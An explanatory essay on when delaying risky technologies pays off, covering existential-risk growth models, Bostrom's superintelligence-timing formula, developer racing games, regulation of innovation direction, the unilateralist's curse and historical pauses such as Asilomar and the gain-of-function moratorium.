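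Suppose that at today's pace of progress, people would spend fifty years at levels of technology with a yearly extinction risk of 0.2%, then fifty at levels with a yearly risk of 0.8%, and after that would be safe. The yearly risks would add up to 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5, which gives about a 61% chance of survival. If progress were twice as fast, people would spend half as long at each level, so the sum would be 0.25 and the chance of survival about 78%. People living through the acceleration might well think it a mistake, because the more dangerous levels would begin after 25 years instead of fifty. If progress stopped at any dangerous level, the risk would continue indefinitely and extinction would eventually be certain.

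The argument holds only if technology eventually becomes safe, because humanity dies out at any speed of progress if the yearly risk never falls towards zero. Everything that affects the risk must also speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the danger from technology grows as (1 + t)^k, where t is time in years, while separate safety measures divide it by (1 + t)². At k = ½, the yearly risk falls fast enough that the total risk over time is finite. If technology alone speeds up and k rises to 1½, the yearly risk still falls, but so slowly that the total has no limit and long-term survival becomes impossible. A technology that helps attackers years before anyone can build the defences resembles this case more than one in which everything speeds up together.

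### Richer societies and safety

The paper's reason for expecting safety measures to keep up is that richer people will pay more for them. In its main example, society can give up some of the consumption that its technology allows in order to be safer. If A is the level of technology and x is the share of possible consumption that people keep, they consume A × x, and the yearly risk is proportional to

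A^α × x^β,

where β is greater than both α and 1. For a given x, better technology is always more dangerous.

If α = 1, β = 2 and technology improves a hundredfold, people who keep only a tenth of what it could produce are still ten times richer than before, and their yearly risk has not changed. If they keep a twentieth, they are five times richer and the risk is a quarter of what it was. Such sacrifices would be painful for a poor society, but a rich one gets little from the last part of its consumption and has more to lose from extinction, as in Jones's model. If utility is curved enough, the yearly risk rises at first and later falls fast enough to make long-term survival possible. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve.

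The sacrifices in this model can include bans on risky production processes. People who expect faster growth should also sacrifice more now, because they have a more valuable future to protect. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's case for speeding up technology in general is therefore compatible with the central claim, which is about holding back harmful technologies.

There is some evidence that societies buy more safety as they get richer. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, cites health's growing share of research and total spending, and a sharp rise since 1970 in the cost of complying with health, safety and environmental rules. But much of this spending protects the people who pay for it, whereas preventing extinction protects everyone. Each country therefore has a reason to let others pay, even as it gets richer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept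 that extreme enough policy failures would reverse their result.

In a revised version, also titled *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) describe a rate of technological growth that minimises total risk. They argue that this rate is typically above zero and "may easily be high". Faster growth increases both consumption and safety up to that rate, but beyond it people have to trade one for the other.

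### When the risk comes from each invention

Moving faster reduces an ongoing risk by shortening the time people are exposed to it, but it does not have this effect on a one-off risk. Suppose future progress consists of fifty inventions, each with a 1% chance of killing everyone when people first try it. The chance of surviving all fifty is 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61%, whether they take fifty years or twenty-five. Stopping for good after ten inventions would raise the chance of survival to 90%.

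Speed does matter if it changes how dangerous each invention is. If people in a hurry skipped precautions and the risk from each invention rose to 1.5%, the chance of survival would fall to 47%. The chance of survival would rise if growth made people rich enough to test each invention more carefully. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that acceleration has an ambiguous overall effect on one-off risks, although sensible policy makes a favourable effect more likely.

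Gene drives and new pathogens fit this case better than the ongoing one. Faster growth elsewhere in the economy may still help with them, since it can pay for better tests.

### Superintelligence and people alive today

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) returns to the person-affecting view and considers only people who already exist. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing disease and reversing ageing. He compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

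His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, people live for another 40 years on average. If the launch succeeds, their yearly risk of death falls to about 0.07%, the rate for healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, it increases average life expectancy when

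(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or when x is below about 97%.

This cut-off depends almost entirely on the assumption of 1,400 remaining years of life. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 to 60 years, the cut-off would be 33%. The original figure also assumes that a life 35 times as long is 35 times as good, yet most people would refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. Bostrom allows for this with a curvature of 0.26, which he bases on studies of how people value length of life. Applied to fixed lifespans of 40 and 1,400 years, this lowers the cut-off only to about 93%. Jones reaches much lower figures mainly because he applies a curvature of 2 or more to consumption and the AI in his model at most doubles life expectancy.

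The 97% is not the risk that Bostrom thinks people should accept, because they can also wait.

### How long to wait for safer AI

In Bostrom's timing model, safety research cuts the risk of a failed launch by the same proportion every year. Let p₀ be the risk today and r the continuous rate at which it falls. Let m₀ = 1 ÷ 40 be the yearly death rate before the launch and m₁ = 1 ÷ 1,400 the rate after a successful one. The delay that gives people the most expected years of life is

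t = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. This is the same as launching as soon as the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r).

With safety progress of 10% a year, that point comes at a risk of 19%. Another year of research would then make the launch about two percentage points safer. But 2.5% of people would die during the year, and about four fifths of them would have survived an immediate launch. The gain and the loss are equal, so further waiting is no longer worthwhile. The formula gives these delays for other rates of progress:

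| Yearly fall in AI risk | Risk at which to launch | Delay if the risk starts at 20% | Delay if it starts at 50% | Delay if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14 years |
| 2% | 54% | None | None | 20 years |
| 5% | 32% | None | 8.8 years | 18 years |
| 10% | 19% | 0.7 years | 9.4 years | 14 years |
| 20% | 10% | 3.2 years | 7.3 years | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
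| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest delays are justified when safety research progresses at a moderate rate, because each year brings enough improvement to make waiting another year worthwhile. If research is very slow, people die waiting for a launch that gets hardly any safer. Very fast research soon delivers most of the achievable safety, which leaves little reason to keep waiting.

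A shorter delay can be more valuable when safety research progresses faster. If the initial risk is 50%, launching immediately gives an average of 700 years of life. With safety progress of 10% a year, the best delay is 9.4 years and raises the average to about 910 years. With progress of 50% a year, a delay of only 3.9 years raises it to about 1,230. A transformation that also speeds up safety research may therefore shorten the best delay while making it more important for people to agree to one.

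### Discounting and the timing of a pause

Discounting can lengthen or shorten the best delay. If life after superintelligence is longer but no better, and the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, a 3% discount rate lengthens the delay from 9.4 to 11.3 years. This is because discounting reduces the value of the extra centuries, most of which are far away, more than the value of the nearer years that a failed launch would destroy. If life afterwards is also twice as good, the same discount rate shortens the delay from 9.2 to 6.7 years, because impatient people want the better life to begin sooner. Even if life afterwards were infinitely good, they should still wait about 3.6 years to improve their chance of reaching it.

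Bostrom doubts that safety research would proceed at a constant rate. Before the final system exists, researchers have to work on weaker ones. Once they have it, they can test it directly and use it to help with the research, so he expects rapid gains for some months and slower ones later. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before releasing it widely, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Slowing development earlier would use up time when each year of research adds less to safety.

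This plan assumes that developers can study the finished system without losing control of it, and that someone can enforce a pause. Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could push work towards military programmes or less careful developers, or become a permanent ban.

### Falling death rates without superintelligence

Critics of the paper ask why the death rate should stay the same until superintelligence arrives. Ordinary medicine might slow ageing first, perhaps with help from less capable AI, and then people would have more time to wait. Bostrom agrees that this would matter, and says that a 90% drop in the rate of age-related decline within five years might justify postponing the launch for fifty years. The critics reply that he examines safety progress in great detail but never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is.

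His timing formula gives a best delay of 9.4 years if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, without discounting. If the death rate before the launch were half as high, the best delay would be about 15 years, and if it were a tenth as high, about 32 years.

Bostrom answers that drugs need long trials and then years to reach most of the world, so weaker AI is unlikely to reduce deaths quickly. He also calculates that if the death rate fell to 1 in 1,400 as soon as the final system existed, the best pauses would be longer, but not dramatically so. This is partly because most of the safety gains come early and partly because he discounts at 3%. At 1.5%, some pauses become much longer. If the death rate did change suddenly around that time, he thinks it would more likely rise, because of new weapons or war, which would be a reason to launch sooner.

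Medical progress can help only people who live long enough to receive it, and a healthy 30-year-old can wait more safely than an 80-year-old. Bostrom therefore expects old and sick people to prefer an earlier launch. Giving extra weight to the worst-off would also make the best launch date earlier.

### People who are not yet born

The other main objection is that Bostrom's calculation leaves out future generations. He acknowledges this and defers an impersonal analysis, which would include them, to later work. His 2003 argument suggests that including them would make a large difference.

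In the timing model, waiting is harmful because 2.5% of people die each year. For someone who cares about humanity's whole future, these deaths are still bad, but new people are born and the future remains open. The yearly chance that humanity dies out before the launch matters most. Suppose that chance is 0.1% and superintelligence would eliminate it. With the same 50% starting risk and progress of 10% a year, the best delay is then about 38 years instead of 9.4, and someone with this view should launch only when the risk is below 1%. They would accept more than a billion ordinary deaths during the delay to protect everyone who might come later.

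Some defenders of speed object to counting 10²³ possible people equally with the eight billion who exist. They argue that this makes the living negligible, which no moral view should do. However, rejecting equal counting doesn't settle the matter in favour of speed. Extinction would kill everyone now alive, and many people care about children and grandchildren who have more years to lose than they do. Fast AI development could also harm living people in ways that Bostrom's model omits, such as mass unemployment or a small group taking power.

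The philosopher David Thorstad replies differently in *High risk, low reward*, arguing that a high level of existential risk makes reducing it less valuable. If humanity faces a constant 0.2% risk of extinction each year, it can expect to last only about 500 more years. Reducing today's risk by one percentage point is then worth about five years of delay, rather than ten million. The astronomical figures depend on a future that is both very long and much safer than the present. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's account of richer societies paying for safety is one reason to expect such a future, but it models what people would do under good policy rather than forecasting what they will do.

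| Issue | Assumption that favours speed | Assumption that favours delay |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts | Only people alive today, especially the old and sick | Everyone who might ever live, if waiting reduces the risk of extinction |
| Extra consumption | Keeps adding to well-being without limit | Soon adds very little |
| Longer lives | Only the risky technology can provide them | Other progress will soon provide them |
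| Danger without the technology | High, and the technology would end it | Low |
| Source of the risk | Years spent at a dangerous level of technology | Each new invention, especially when people hurry |
| Effect of faster progress | Dangers and defences arrive sooner together | Dangers arrive sooner but defences do not |
| Response to greater wealth | Societies pay for more safety | Each country leaves the expense to others |
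| Safety research during a delay | Very slow, or so fast that a short wait is enough | Steady progress at a middling rate |
| Discounting | High, if life afterwards would be much better | High, if life afterwards would only be longer |
| Length of the future | Short, because high risk continues for ever | Very long, once people get through the present dangers |

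## How developers' choice of projects sets the pace

In most of the models so far, a planner decides how fast a technology spreads or when it arrives. In practice, the pace of innovation depends on what thousands of firms, laboratories and funders choose to work on, each weighing its own rewards against its own risks. A policy of delay works only by changing those choices, so its effect depends on what developers do instead.

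### Private and social damage

Private damage is the part of a harm that falls on the developer or adopter, and social damage is the whole harm to society. Acemoglu and Lensman add this distinction to their growth model by putting a private firm in charge of each sector. The firm keeps all the output but bears only the private damage. It follows the planner's rule but compares its private damage with the threshold L. Because private damage is never larger than social damage, no firm waits longer than the planner would want, and most wait less.

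In their example, private damage is the square root of social damage, so a sector whose social damage would be 4 times its output has private damage of only 2 times its output. As long as no disaster occurs, adoption proceeds as follows.

| Year | Planner, 2.6% growth | Firms, 2.6% growth | Planner, 3.8% growth | Firms, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% | 7% | 5% | 12% |
| 30 | 29% | 92% | 14% | 37% |
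| 40 | 78% | All | 30% | 97% |
| 50 | All | All | 58% | All |

Firms finish about 13 years too early with the slower technology and about 19 years too early with the faster one. In this example, faster progress makes restraining firms more important, although the comparison is as sensitive to the discount rate as the planner's dates were.

Firms may also adopt AI in the wrong order, with the more dangerous use first. Suppose that AI would do social damage of 4 on a social media platform, mostly by spreading disinformation, but the platform itself would bear only 1.2. In a school, the social damage would be 2 and the private damage 1.8. At 2.6% growth, the planner would let the school switch around year 29 and the platform around year 40. If they decide for themselves, the school switches around year 27, but the platform switches around year 21 because other people bear most of the damage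 it does.

### Taxes and sandboxes

The simplest remedy is to charge each sector for the damage it ignores. The correct yearly tax is

μλη × (δ − γ) × Qₙ ÷ (ρ − gₙ),

where γ is private damage and the other symbols are the same as before. In year 21 the platform would owe about 40% of its output and the school less than 3%. By year 40 the platform's rate would be down to about 16%, because a disaster has come to look less likely. The amount of tax eventually falls to zero only if λ, the yearly chance that an impending disaster arrives, is higher than the technology's growth rate. If the technology grows faster than that, the tax has to keep rising.

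A government may not know enough to set a separate rate for every sector. A single rate would delay adoption, but Acemoglu and Lensman prove that it cannot change the order in which sectors adopt the technology. Any rate high enough to delay adoption by the platform until year 40 would delay adoption by the school even longer.

They suggest a different kind of sandbox from the small customer trials described earlier. Under it, sectors whose social damage is below some limit may choose freely, and the rest must wait until a set date. A limit of 3 and a date of year 40 would hold back the platform without affecting the school. Some rule of this kind always improves on having no policy, and adding a uniform tax improves the outcome further. Regulators need to know roughly which uses are the most harmful. The European Union's AI Act makes a similar distinction by singling out "high risk" uses.

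This remedy works only if people can confine the technology to certain uses. A regulator can stop a platform from installing a program, but once anyone can download it, a rule about which sectors may use it does little to restrain people who intend to misuse it.

### Two paths of research

Rules about use also affect research, because few people will pay to improve a product that nobody is allowed to buy. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) models an economy with two research paths, A and B. Half of the sectors are better suited to A and half to B. In each of two periods, a fixed number of scientists choose between the paths, and a path is more likely to advance a step if more of them work on it. Either path may turn out to be harmful, and people learn this only by using it.

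Without regulation, scientists move towards whichever path is ahead. If only A advances in the first period, more than half of them work on A in the second. Another step on A will sell well whatever happens on B, while a step on B can at best catch up. Gans gives the example of nuclear power, where the light-water reactor took the lead because the United States chose it for submarines, although heavy-water designs initially had lower running costs and were probably safer.

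Gans finds that scientists should sometimes "double down" on A after it proves harmful, continuing to work on it rather than switching to B. Suppose that each step adds 1 unit of benefit and that a harmful path does 1.5 units of harm, however advanced it is. After one step, A is worth 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so nobody should use it. A second step would raise its value to 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. The first step on B would be worth 1 − 1.5μ, where μ is the chance that B is harmful too. If μ is 20%, that is 0.7, and most of the scientists should work on B. If μ is 40%, it is 0.4, and most should work on A.

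Doubling down makes sense only if a technology's benefits can outgrow its harm. If the harm grew in proportion to quality, as Acemoglu and Lensman assume, a path that did more harm than good would never become worth using. The same is true if the harm is more than 2 units, because the benefits of even the most advanced version in the model would not outweigh it.

Gans then ranks four policies towards a path that has proved harmful:

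- A ban on research does worst. People go on using the first, harmful version, and nobody may improve it.
- A ban on use is better, because it stops the harm.
- A tax equal to the harm is at least as good as a ban on use. Scientists can still work towards a second version that is worth using even after the tax.
- Liability, which makes firms pay for harm after it occurs, is at least as good as the tax. The tax applies only to a path that has already proved harmful, so adopters of B ignore the risk that B is harmful too. Under liability, they expect to pay for it.

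Firms cannot pay more than they have. A firm that gains 1 unit from B and does 1.5 units of harm pays at most 1, so at a 40% chance of harm its expected payment is 0.4 instead of 0.6. Gans still ranks liability first, but he accepts that very large harms strengthen the case for bans. An engineered pandemic could do more damage than any developer could pay for, and after an extinction nobody would be left to claim compensation. The ranking is therefore most useful for harms that a solvent firm could compensate for.

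### Quick projects and crowded fields

Developers can choose badly even when none of their projects is dangerous. According to *The direction of innovation* (Bryan and Lemus, 2017), this can happen because firms race to make easy but less valuable discoveries before their rivals do, and because they take on difficult inventions where they can keep a larger share of the value.

*R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation* (Bryan, Lemus and Marshall, 2022) illustrates the race with a vaccine and a drug for the same disease. The vaccine is worth 10 if invented first and the drug is worth 6, but each is worth half as much if invented second. Inventing the vaccine first therefore gives a total of 10 + 3 = 13, and inventing the drug first gives 6 + 5 = 11.

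Suppose a firm working alone would find the vaccine at a rate of 10% a year and the drug at 20%, and the discount rate is 5%. Then society does better if everyone works on the vaccine first. One firm, or two competing firms, will do so even without any policy. Three firms won't, because any one of them can do better by switching to the drug. A firm with many rivals will probably lose the race for the vaccine, so it prefers a prize it can win quickly.

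Higher rewards make this worse by attracting more firms. Bryan and colleagues estimated the effect for the first six months of the Covid-19 pandemic, before governments began large vaccine subsidies, and concluded that 74% more firms would have worked on vaccines under the best allocation. Most of the gap arose because firms earn only part of what a vaccine is worth to society, and racing explained a smaller part. These estimates come from a model fitted to firms' choices, so they depend on its assumptions about what each invention was worth.

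The informal case for delay rests partly on the expectation that a transformation would bring defences. If AI made research cheaper and more firms entered each field, they might produce many quick inventions and neglect slow ones such as vaccines. Funders could correct this by promising in advance to buy the slower product, or by subsidising work on it. Governments could also let competing firms do research together. Buying patents from inventors would not help, because the extra reward would attract still more firms. Bryan and Lemus argue that good policy must account for inventions that firms could have made but did not, which ordinary patents and prizes fail to do. In an earlier abstract of their paper, quoted by Marginal Revolution (2017), they add that patents and prizes may do worse than no policy.

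*On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) shows that markets put too many researchers into the most rewarding fields and tackle good problems too soon. In a crowded field, an extra researcher mostly makes discoveries that others would have made slightly later. The firms' lost profits therefore overstate the loss to society from holding some of those researchers back. *Distorted Innovation* (Acemoglu, 2023) combines estimates from several industries and finds that such distortions in the direction of research can be substantial.

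### What happens when one line slows down

Suppose 100 researchers each produce 1 unit of progress a year, with 40 working on a dangerous line of research and 60 on other things. If a government forbids the dangerous line, the result depends on how that line relates to the other work and on whom the rule covers.

If the lines of research are close substitutes, all 40 researchers on the dangerous line move to other work and are 90% as productive there. If the dangerous line supplied tools to all the other researchers, they lose a third of their productivity, and perhaps only half of the 40 find new work. If the rule covers only half of the 40, the other half carry on abroad, and 15 foreign researchers may leave other projects to take over the abandoned work.

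| Setting | Progress on the dangerous line | Progress elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Close substitutes | 0 | 96 | 96 |
| Others depend on the line | 0 | 53 | 53 |
| Rivals take over | 35 | 63 | 98 |

The restriction nearly halves total progress when other work depends on the dangerous line, but merely redirects it when good substitutes exist. This difference greatly affects how long a delay is worthwhile. In the earlier worked example, waiting gave up 1 unit of benefit a year and broke even at ten years. If 40 units of progress correspond to that 1 unit of benefit, the yearly loss falls to 0.1 with close substitutes and rises to about 1.2 when other work depends on the line. The break-even wait is then a hundred years with close substitutes and less than nine years when other work depends on the line.

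When rivals take over the restricted work, total progress hardly changes, but the dangerous line of research also slows by only an eighth, so a result that would have taken seven years takes eight. The people who reach it are outside the restriction's control.

Researchers also take time to change direction. *Spillovers and the Direction of Innovation* (Donald, 2023) studies the shift from dirty to clean technology in American transport and electricity. It finds that the size and speed of a redirection depend on how easily one technology can replace the other in production and on how much knowledge passes between them. Someone planning to hold back a technology can check both beforehand. For example, a pathogen laboratory whose methods carry over to safer vaccine work is easier to redirect than one whose staff and equipment have no other use.

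### A race in which stopping ends the danger

Rivals may also refuse to slow down because each expects the others to continue. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei added that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, ask when two such firms would stop. Each firm develops at full speed until it stops for good. Its profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While either firm continues, a disaster could end both firms' profits, and the hazard rate stays the same or rises as the leading technology advances. The danger ends once both have stopped, so each advance carries a one-off risk.

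If each firm can see at once when the other stops, the race has a limit. A firm level with its rival gains by going on alone only while its profits would grow proportionally faster than the hazard rate. When the hazard rate catches up, a firm can safely stop, because it knows that its rival will see this and stop too. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the leading technology never goes beyond this limit and always goes at least as far as a firm would take it if its rival had never advanced.

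The ceiling can still be far too high. In one of their examples, the prize grows by 30% for each year of development, and the hazard rate starts at 20% a year and grows by 40% a year, with all rates continuous. If the firms split the market evenly whatever they do, they stop after about one year, and the chance of disaster is 22%. If a one-year lead instead wins a firm 73% of the market, they stop after between 1.9 and 3.5 years, and the chance of disaster is between 44% and 78%, even though both firms are rational and fully informed.

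The race is more dangerous when firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. A firm that stops falls behind until its rival finds out, and if this takes too long, both may race forever, which makes disaster certain. If firms find out fast enough, they do stop, and the average amount by which they pass the ceiling shrinks towards zero as the delay gets shorter. In another example, where disaster would come after one year on average, racing forever is an equilibrium only if firms take more than 15 years on average to find out, so slow monitoring is a smaller problem there than distrust.

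Fudenberg and Koh study distrust by supposing that a firm may face a rival that will never stop. They use the same example, with news taking an average of two years. If each firm thinks there is less than about a 9% chance that its rival is rational, every equilibrium leads to disaster. Between 9% and 17%, the firms may stop together at once or race forever, depending on what each expects. Above 17%, two rational firms probably stop, and at 50% they race forever at most about 4% of the time. But one firm that never stops is enough to cause the disaster, and at 50% there is a three-in-four chance that at least one of the two is such a firm.

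Faster monitoring can weaken restraint. If each firm thinks there is an 8% chance that its rival is rational, they can agree to stop together if each would take more than about 2.3 years to learn whether the other had stopped. When that delay is between about seven months and 2.3 years, each firm prefers to keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops. Restraint becomes possible again when the delay is less than about seven months, because stopping first is then worthwhile.

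The ceiling also depends on stopping being permanent. If a firm can restart, its rival has less reason to stop too, although the threat of restarting may also lead both to stop earlier. If the danger remains after everyone stops, firms are restrained by how fast the risk is growing. Firms that already face a severe risk have less future profit to protect, so they may accept more risk.

### A race against a moving safety threshold

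*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can slow down, pause and restart development. Safety research and institutions advance at a steady rate, slower than development at full speed. There is no danger while the leading firm stays at or below the level that safety has reached. If it goes above that level, the danger lasts until safety catches up, even if both firms pause.

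The two firms can race forever or pace themselves, which means advancing only as fast as safety does. Which of these is an equilibrium depends on the hazard rate above the safety level. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own development raises its profits, β the rate at which its rival's development lowers them, and g the speed of safety work as a fraction of full-speed development. If the hazard rate is the same everywhere above the safety level, the two cut-offs are

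(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α.

Below the first, pacing cannot last. Between them, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Above the second, pacing is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not. (If the hazard rises with distance from safety, a weighted average takes its place.)

The table starts with α at 10% a year, β at 5% and safety work at half of full speed. The last row doubles the top speed of development and leaves safety work unchanged.

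| Case | Firms only race | Firms may race or pace | Firms can pace but will not race forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety moves at half of full speed | Below 2.5% a year | 2.5% to 5% | Above 5% |
| Safety moves at 80% of full speed | Below 1% | 1% to 2% | Above 2% |
| Development can go twice as fast | Below 7.5% | 7.5% to 15% | Above 15% |

A hazard rate of 6% a year is enough to stop permanent racing in the first case. In the last case, firms facing the same hazard do nothing but race, and the chance of a disaster within ten years is about 45%. Faster progress makes firms less willing to restrain themselves here, even though it may be a reason for society to want more restraint.

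The right remedy also differs between the columns. In the middle one, both firms would earn more by pacing, so an agreement or a shared expectation may be enough. In the first column, an agreement between the firms would not help, because each counts only its own lost profits and would rather race even if it could rely on the other to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would restrain themselves more readily if they also counted the losses to everyone else, which a tax or liability would try to make them do.

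Restraint also has to begin early. If the leading firm is two years of development ahead of safety, and safety work advances half as fast as development, a pause must last four years to remove the danger. At a risk of 6% a year, the chance of a disaster during the pause is about 21%. If the lead is large enough, the wait is so long and dangerous that even firms willing to keep pace with safety will race instead.

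Hidden progress also makes pacing harder to sustain. AI companies often use new models internally before releasing them, so a rival may learn of a breakthrough months late. In the first case of the table, a firm that secretly speeds up gains a half-year lead if its rivals take a year to find out. For hazard rates in the middle column, pacing survives only if this lag is short enough, but when the danger is high enough, it can survive any lag. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could let outside evaluators track their internal models, which would let rivals respond sooner.

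Both models have only two firms, with identical profits, and in the second, safety work proceeds at the same speed whatever the firms do. A regulator therefore cannot use the models' thresholds to estimate what hazard rate real companies would tolerate. The models are more useful for working out why companies are not slowing down, since distrust, secrecy and indifference to other people's losses need different remedies.

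### The unilateralist's curse

A developer may release something harmful even if it cares about everyone and has nothing to gain. Suppose that ten laboratories can each publish the same method, and that publication would do 1 unit of net harm. None of them knows this. Each makes its own estimate, which is right on average but has a standard deviation of 1, and publishes if it expects a net benefit. A single laboratory would make that mistake about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one of the ten does so is

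1 − 0.84¹⁰ ≈ 82%.

When any one member of a group can act for all of them, the most optimistic member decides, and that member has probably made the largest error. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. It is worst for technologies that are hard to reverse, because once one member publishes, the others cannot undo it.

If all ten laboratories average their estimates and their errors are independent, the chance that they wrongly publish falls below 0.1%. If they cannot communicate, each can instead publish only when it expects a benefit of at least 1.1 units, which brings the group's chance of error back to 16%. In practice their errors would be correlated, because they read the same papers and share the same assumptions. This weakens the unilateralist's curse but also makes averaging less effective.

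The opposite problem arises when any one member can block an action. If a gene drive would bring 1 unit of net benefit and ten neighbouring countries each had a veto, the same errors would stop it 82% of the time. Requiring unanimous consent therefore protects people from bad releases but also blocks many good ones. A majority vote, or a joint assessment that all ten agree to follow, would reduce both kinds of mistake.

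Faster progress is likely to increase the number of people who can act alone. With twenty laboratories instead of ten, the chance of a mistaken publication rises from 82% to 97%. A delay that relies on everyone's voluntary restraint therefore becomes harder to maintain as the tools get cheaper, so it is best to set up a joint decision while only a few laboratories can do the work.

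## The record of technologies held back

Biologists made a joint decision of this kind in 1974, when only a few laboratories could splice genes. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, lists valuable technologies that people have slowed for reasons of safety or ethics, including nuclear power, fracking and human cloning, and concludes that such restraint is common. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, reviews a similar list and finds that no ban was completely effective. These findings are compatible, because an imperfect ban may still delay a technology.

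Sandberg also finds that bans tend to work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible equipment, when few people want it, or when a single body decides on the ban and enforces it. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, when they have strong reasons to want it, or when many parties are involved.

The table covers three cases from biology and four from AI. They include one appeal that developers ignored and one plan that governments have not adopted.

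| What people held back, or tried to | Who decided | Length of the delay | Who could break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some gene-splicing experiments | Scientists, then their funders | 7 months from 1974, and years for some experiments | Any well-equipped laboratory |
| Research that makes pathogens more dangerous | The US government, as a funder | 38 months from 2014, and again from May 2025 | Laboratories with private or foreign money |
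| Mirror bacteria | Scientists and advisory bodies | Since December 2024 | Nobody yet |
| The full version of GPT-2, a text-writing AI | OpenAI | 9 months in 2019 | Anyone with about $50,000 of computing |
| AI more powerful than GPT-4 | Nobody, though a 2023 letter asked for six months | None | Every developer |
| Superintelligence | The US and China, in a 2026 proposal | 10 years, if they agreed | A state or company with hidden computers |
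| Methods for attacking some encryption | AI companies and the US government | Since some time in 2026 | Anyone who finds the same weaknesses |

### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in hamsters, and other scientists feared that the bacteria could escape and spread cancer, so he postponed the experiment. Two years later Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen demonstrated a much easier way to splice genes, so restraint by a single laboratory no longer achieved much.

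In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Boyer and Cohen, published a letter in *Science* called *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They asked scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new toxins, new resistance to antibiotics, or DNA from animal viruses. They admitted that these risks were possible rather than demonstrated, and that some worthwhile research would have to wait.

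Nobody had the power to enforce the pause, but Berg later wrote that scientists observed it everywhere. This is plausible for open research, since the field was small and several of its leaders had signed the letter. It is less plausible for secret research. At about the same time, the Soviet Union was setting up Biopreparat, which went on to use genetic engineering to develop biological weapons.

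The general pause lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to replace the pause with precautions matched to the likely danger of each experiment. The safest experiments could go ahead in ordinary laboratories. Riskier ones needed sealed rooms, weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, or both. A few experiments remained off limits. The organisers wrote in their summary that later research might show that many of the dangers were smaller than they feared.

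Some researchers waited much longer than seven months. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American medical research, did not issue its rules until June 1976, and the first weakened bacteria took more than a year to develop. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, then stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT until February 1977, when a panel of residents recommended allowing them under extra conditions.

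Scientists used the time to test their fears. In 1977 specialists in gut infections concluded that inserted DNA was very unlikely to turn the standard laboratory bacterium into one that could cause an epidemic. NIH researchers then put DNA from a mouse virus into that bacterium, inside a high-security laboratory, and exposed mice to it. They reported in 1979 that the DNA was far less infectious in this form than as part of the virus. Meanwhile, the permitted experiments caused no apparent harm. The NIH relaxed its rules at the end of 1978 and several more times in the early 1980s, until most experiments were exempt.

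The clearest loss was in work on human insulin, which bacteria can make if they carry the right gene. In 1978 a Harvard group had to take its experiment to a military laboratory in England because the rules required the highest security for human DNA. Genentech avoided that requirement by building its gene chemically, and it produced human insulin first. American regulators approved the product in 1982. The rules held back one route to insulin, but they may not have delayed the medicine much.

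The speed of progress did influence the decision. Gene splicing had suddenly become easy, and Berg and his colleagues wanted an agreement before many more laboratories took it up. But they did not argue that some later technology would bring the same benefits and that society would therefore lose little by waiting.

Asilomar is weak evidence that pauses prevent disasters, because these experiments probably carried little danger. It is better evidence that people can relax restrictions once they know more. The rules worked somewhat like the adaptive speed limit described earlier, loosening as evidence came in. However, the NIH loosened them for scientists who wanted to resume work and could tell the agency exactly which rules hindered it.

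### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

In 2011 two groups, one in the Netherlands and one in Wisconsin, reported versions of bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. They wanted to learn which natural strains might start a pandemic. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause, which they extended to a year while governments reviewed their rules.

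In October 2014, the White House stopped new funding for experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS more dangerous or easier to catch through the air, and asked researchers who already had federal grants for such work to stop voluntarily. The pause followed two accidents at federal laboratories that year. Staff at one may have been exposed to live anthrax, and workers at another found forgotten vials of smallpox.

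The pause at first covered 21 projects, but the NIH later let ten of them continue. Five of those ten concerned MERS, a respiratory disease that was killing about a third of the people known to have caught it. Ordinary mice do not catch MERS, so researchers wanted a virus adapted to mice to test drugs and vaccines. The exemptions reduced the losses from the pause, but they also showed that it had included some research officials thought worth continuing.

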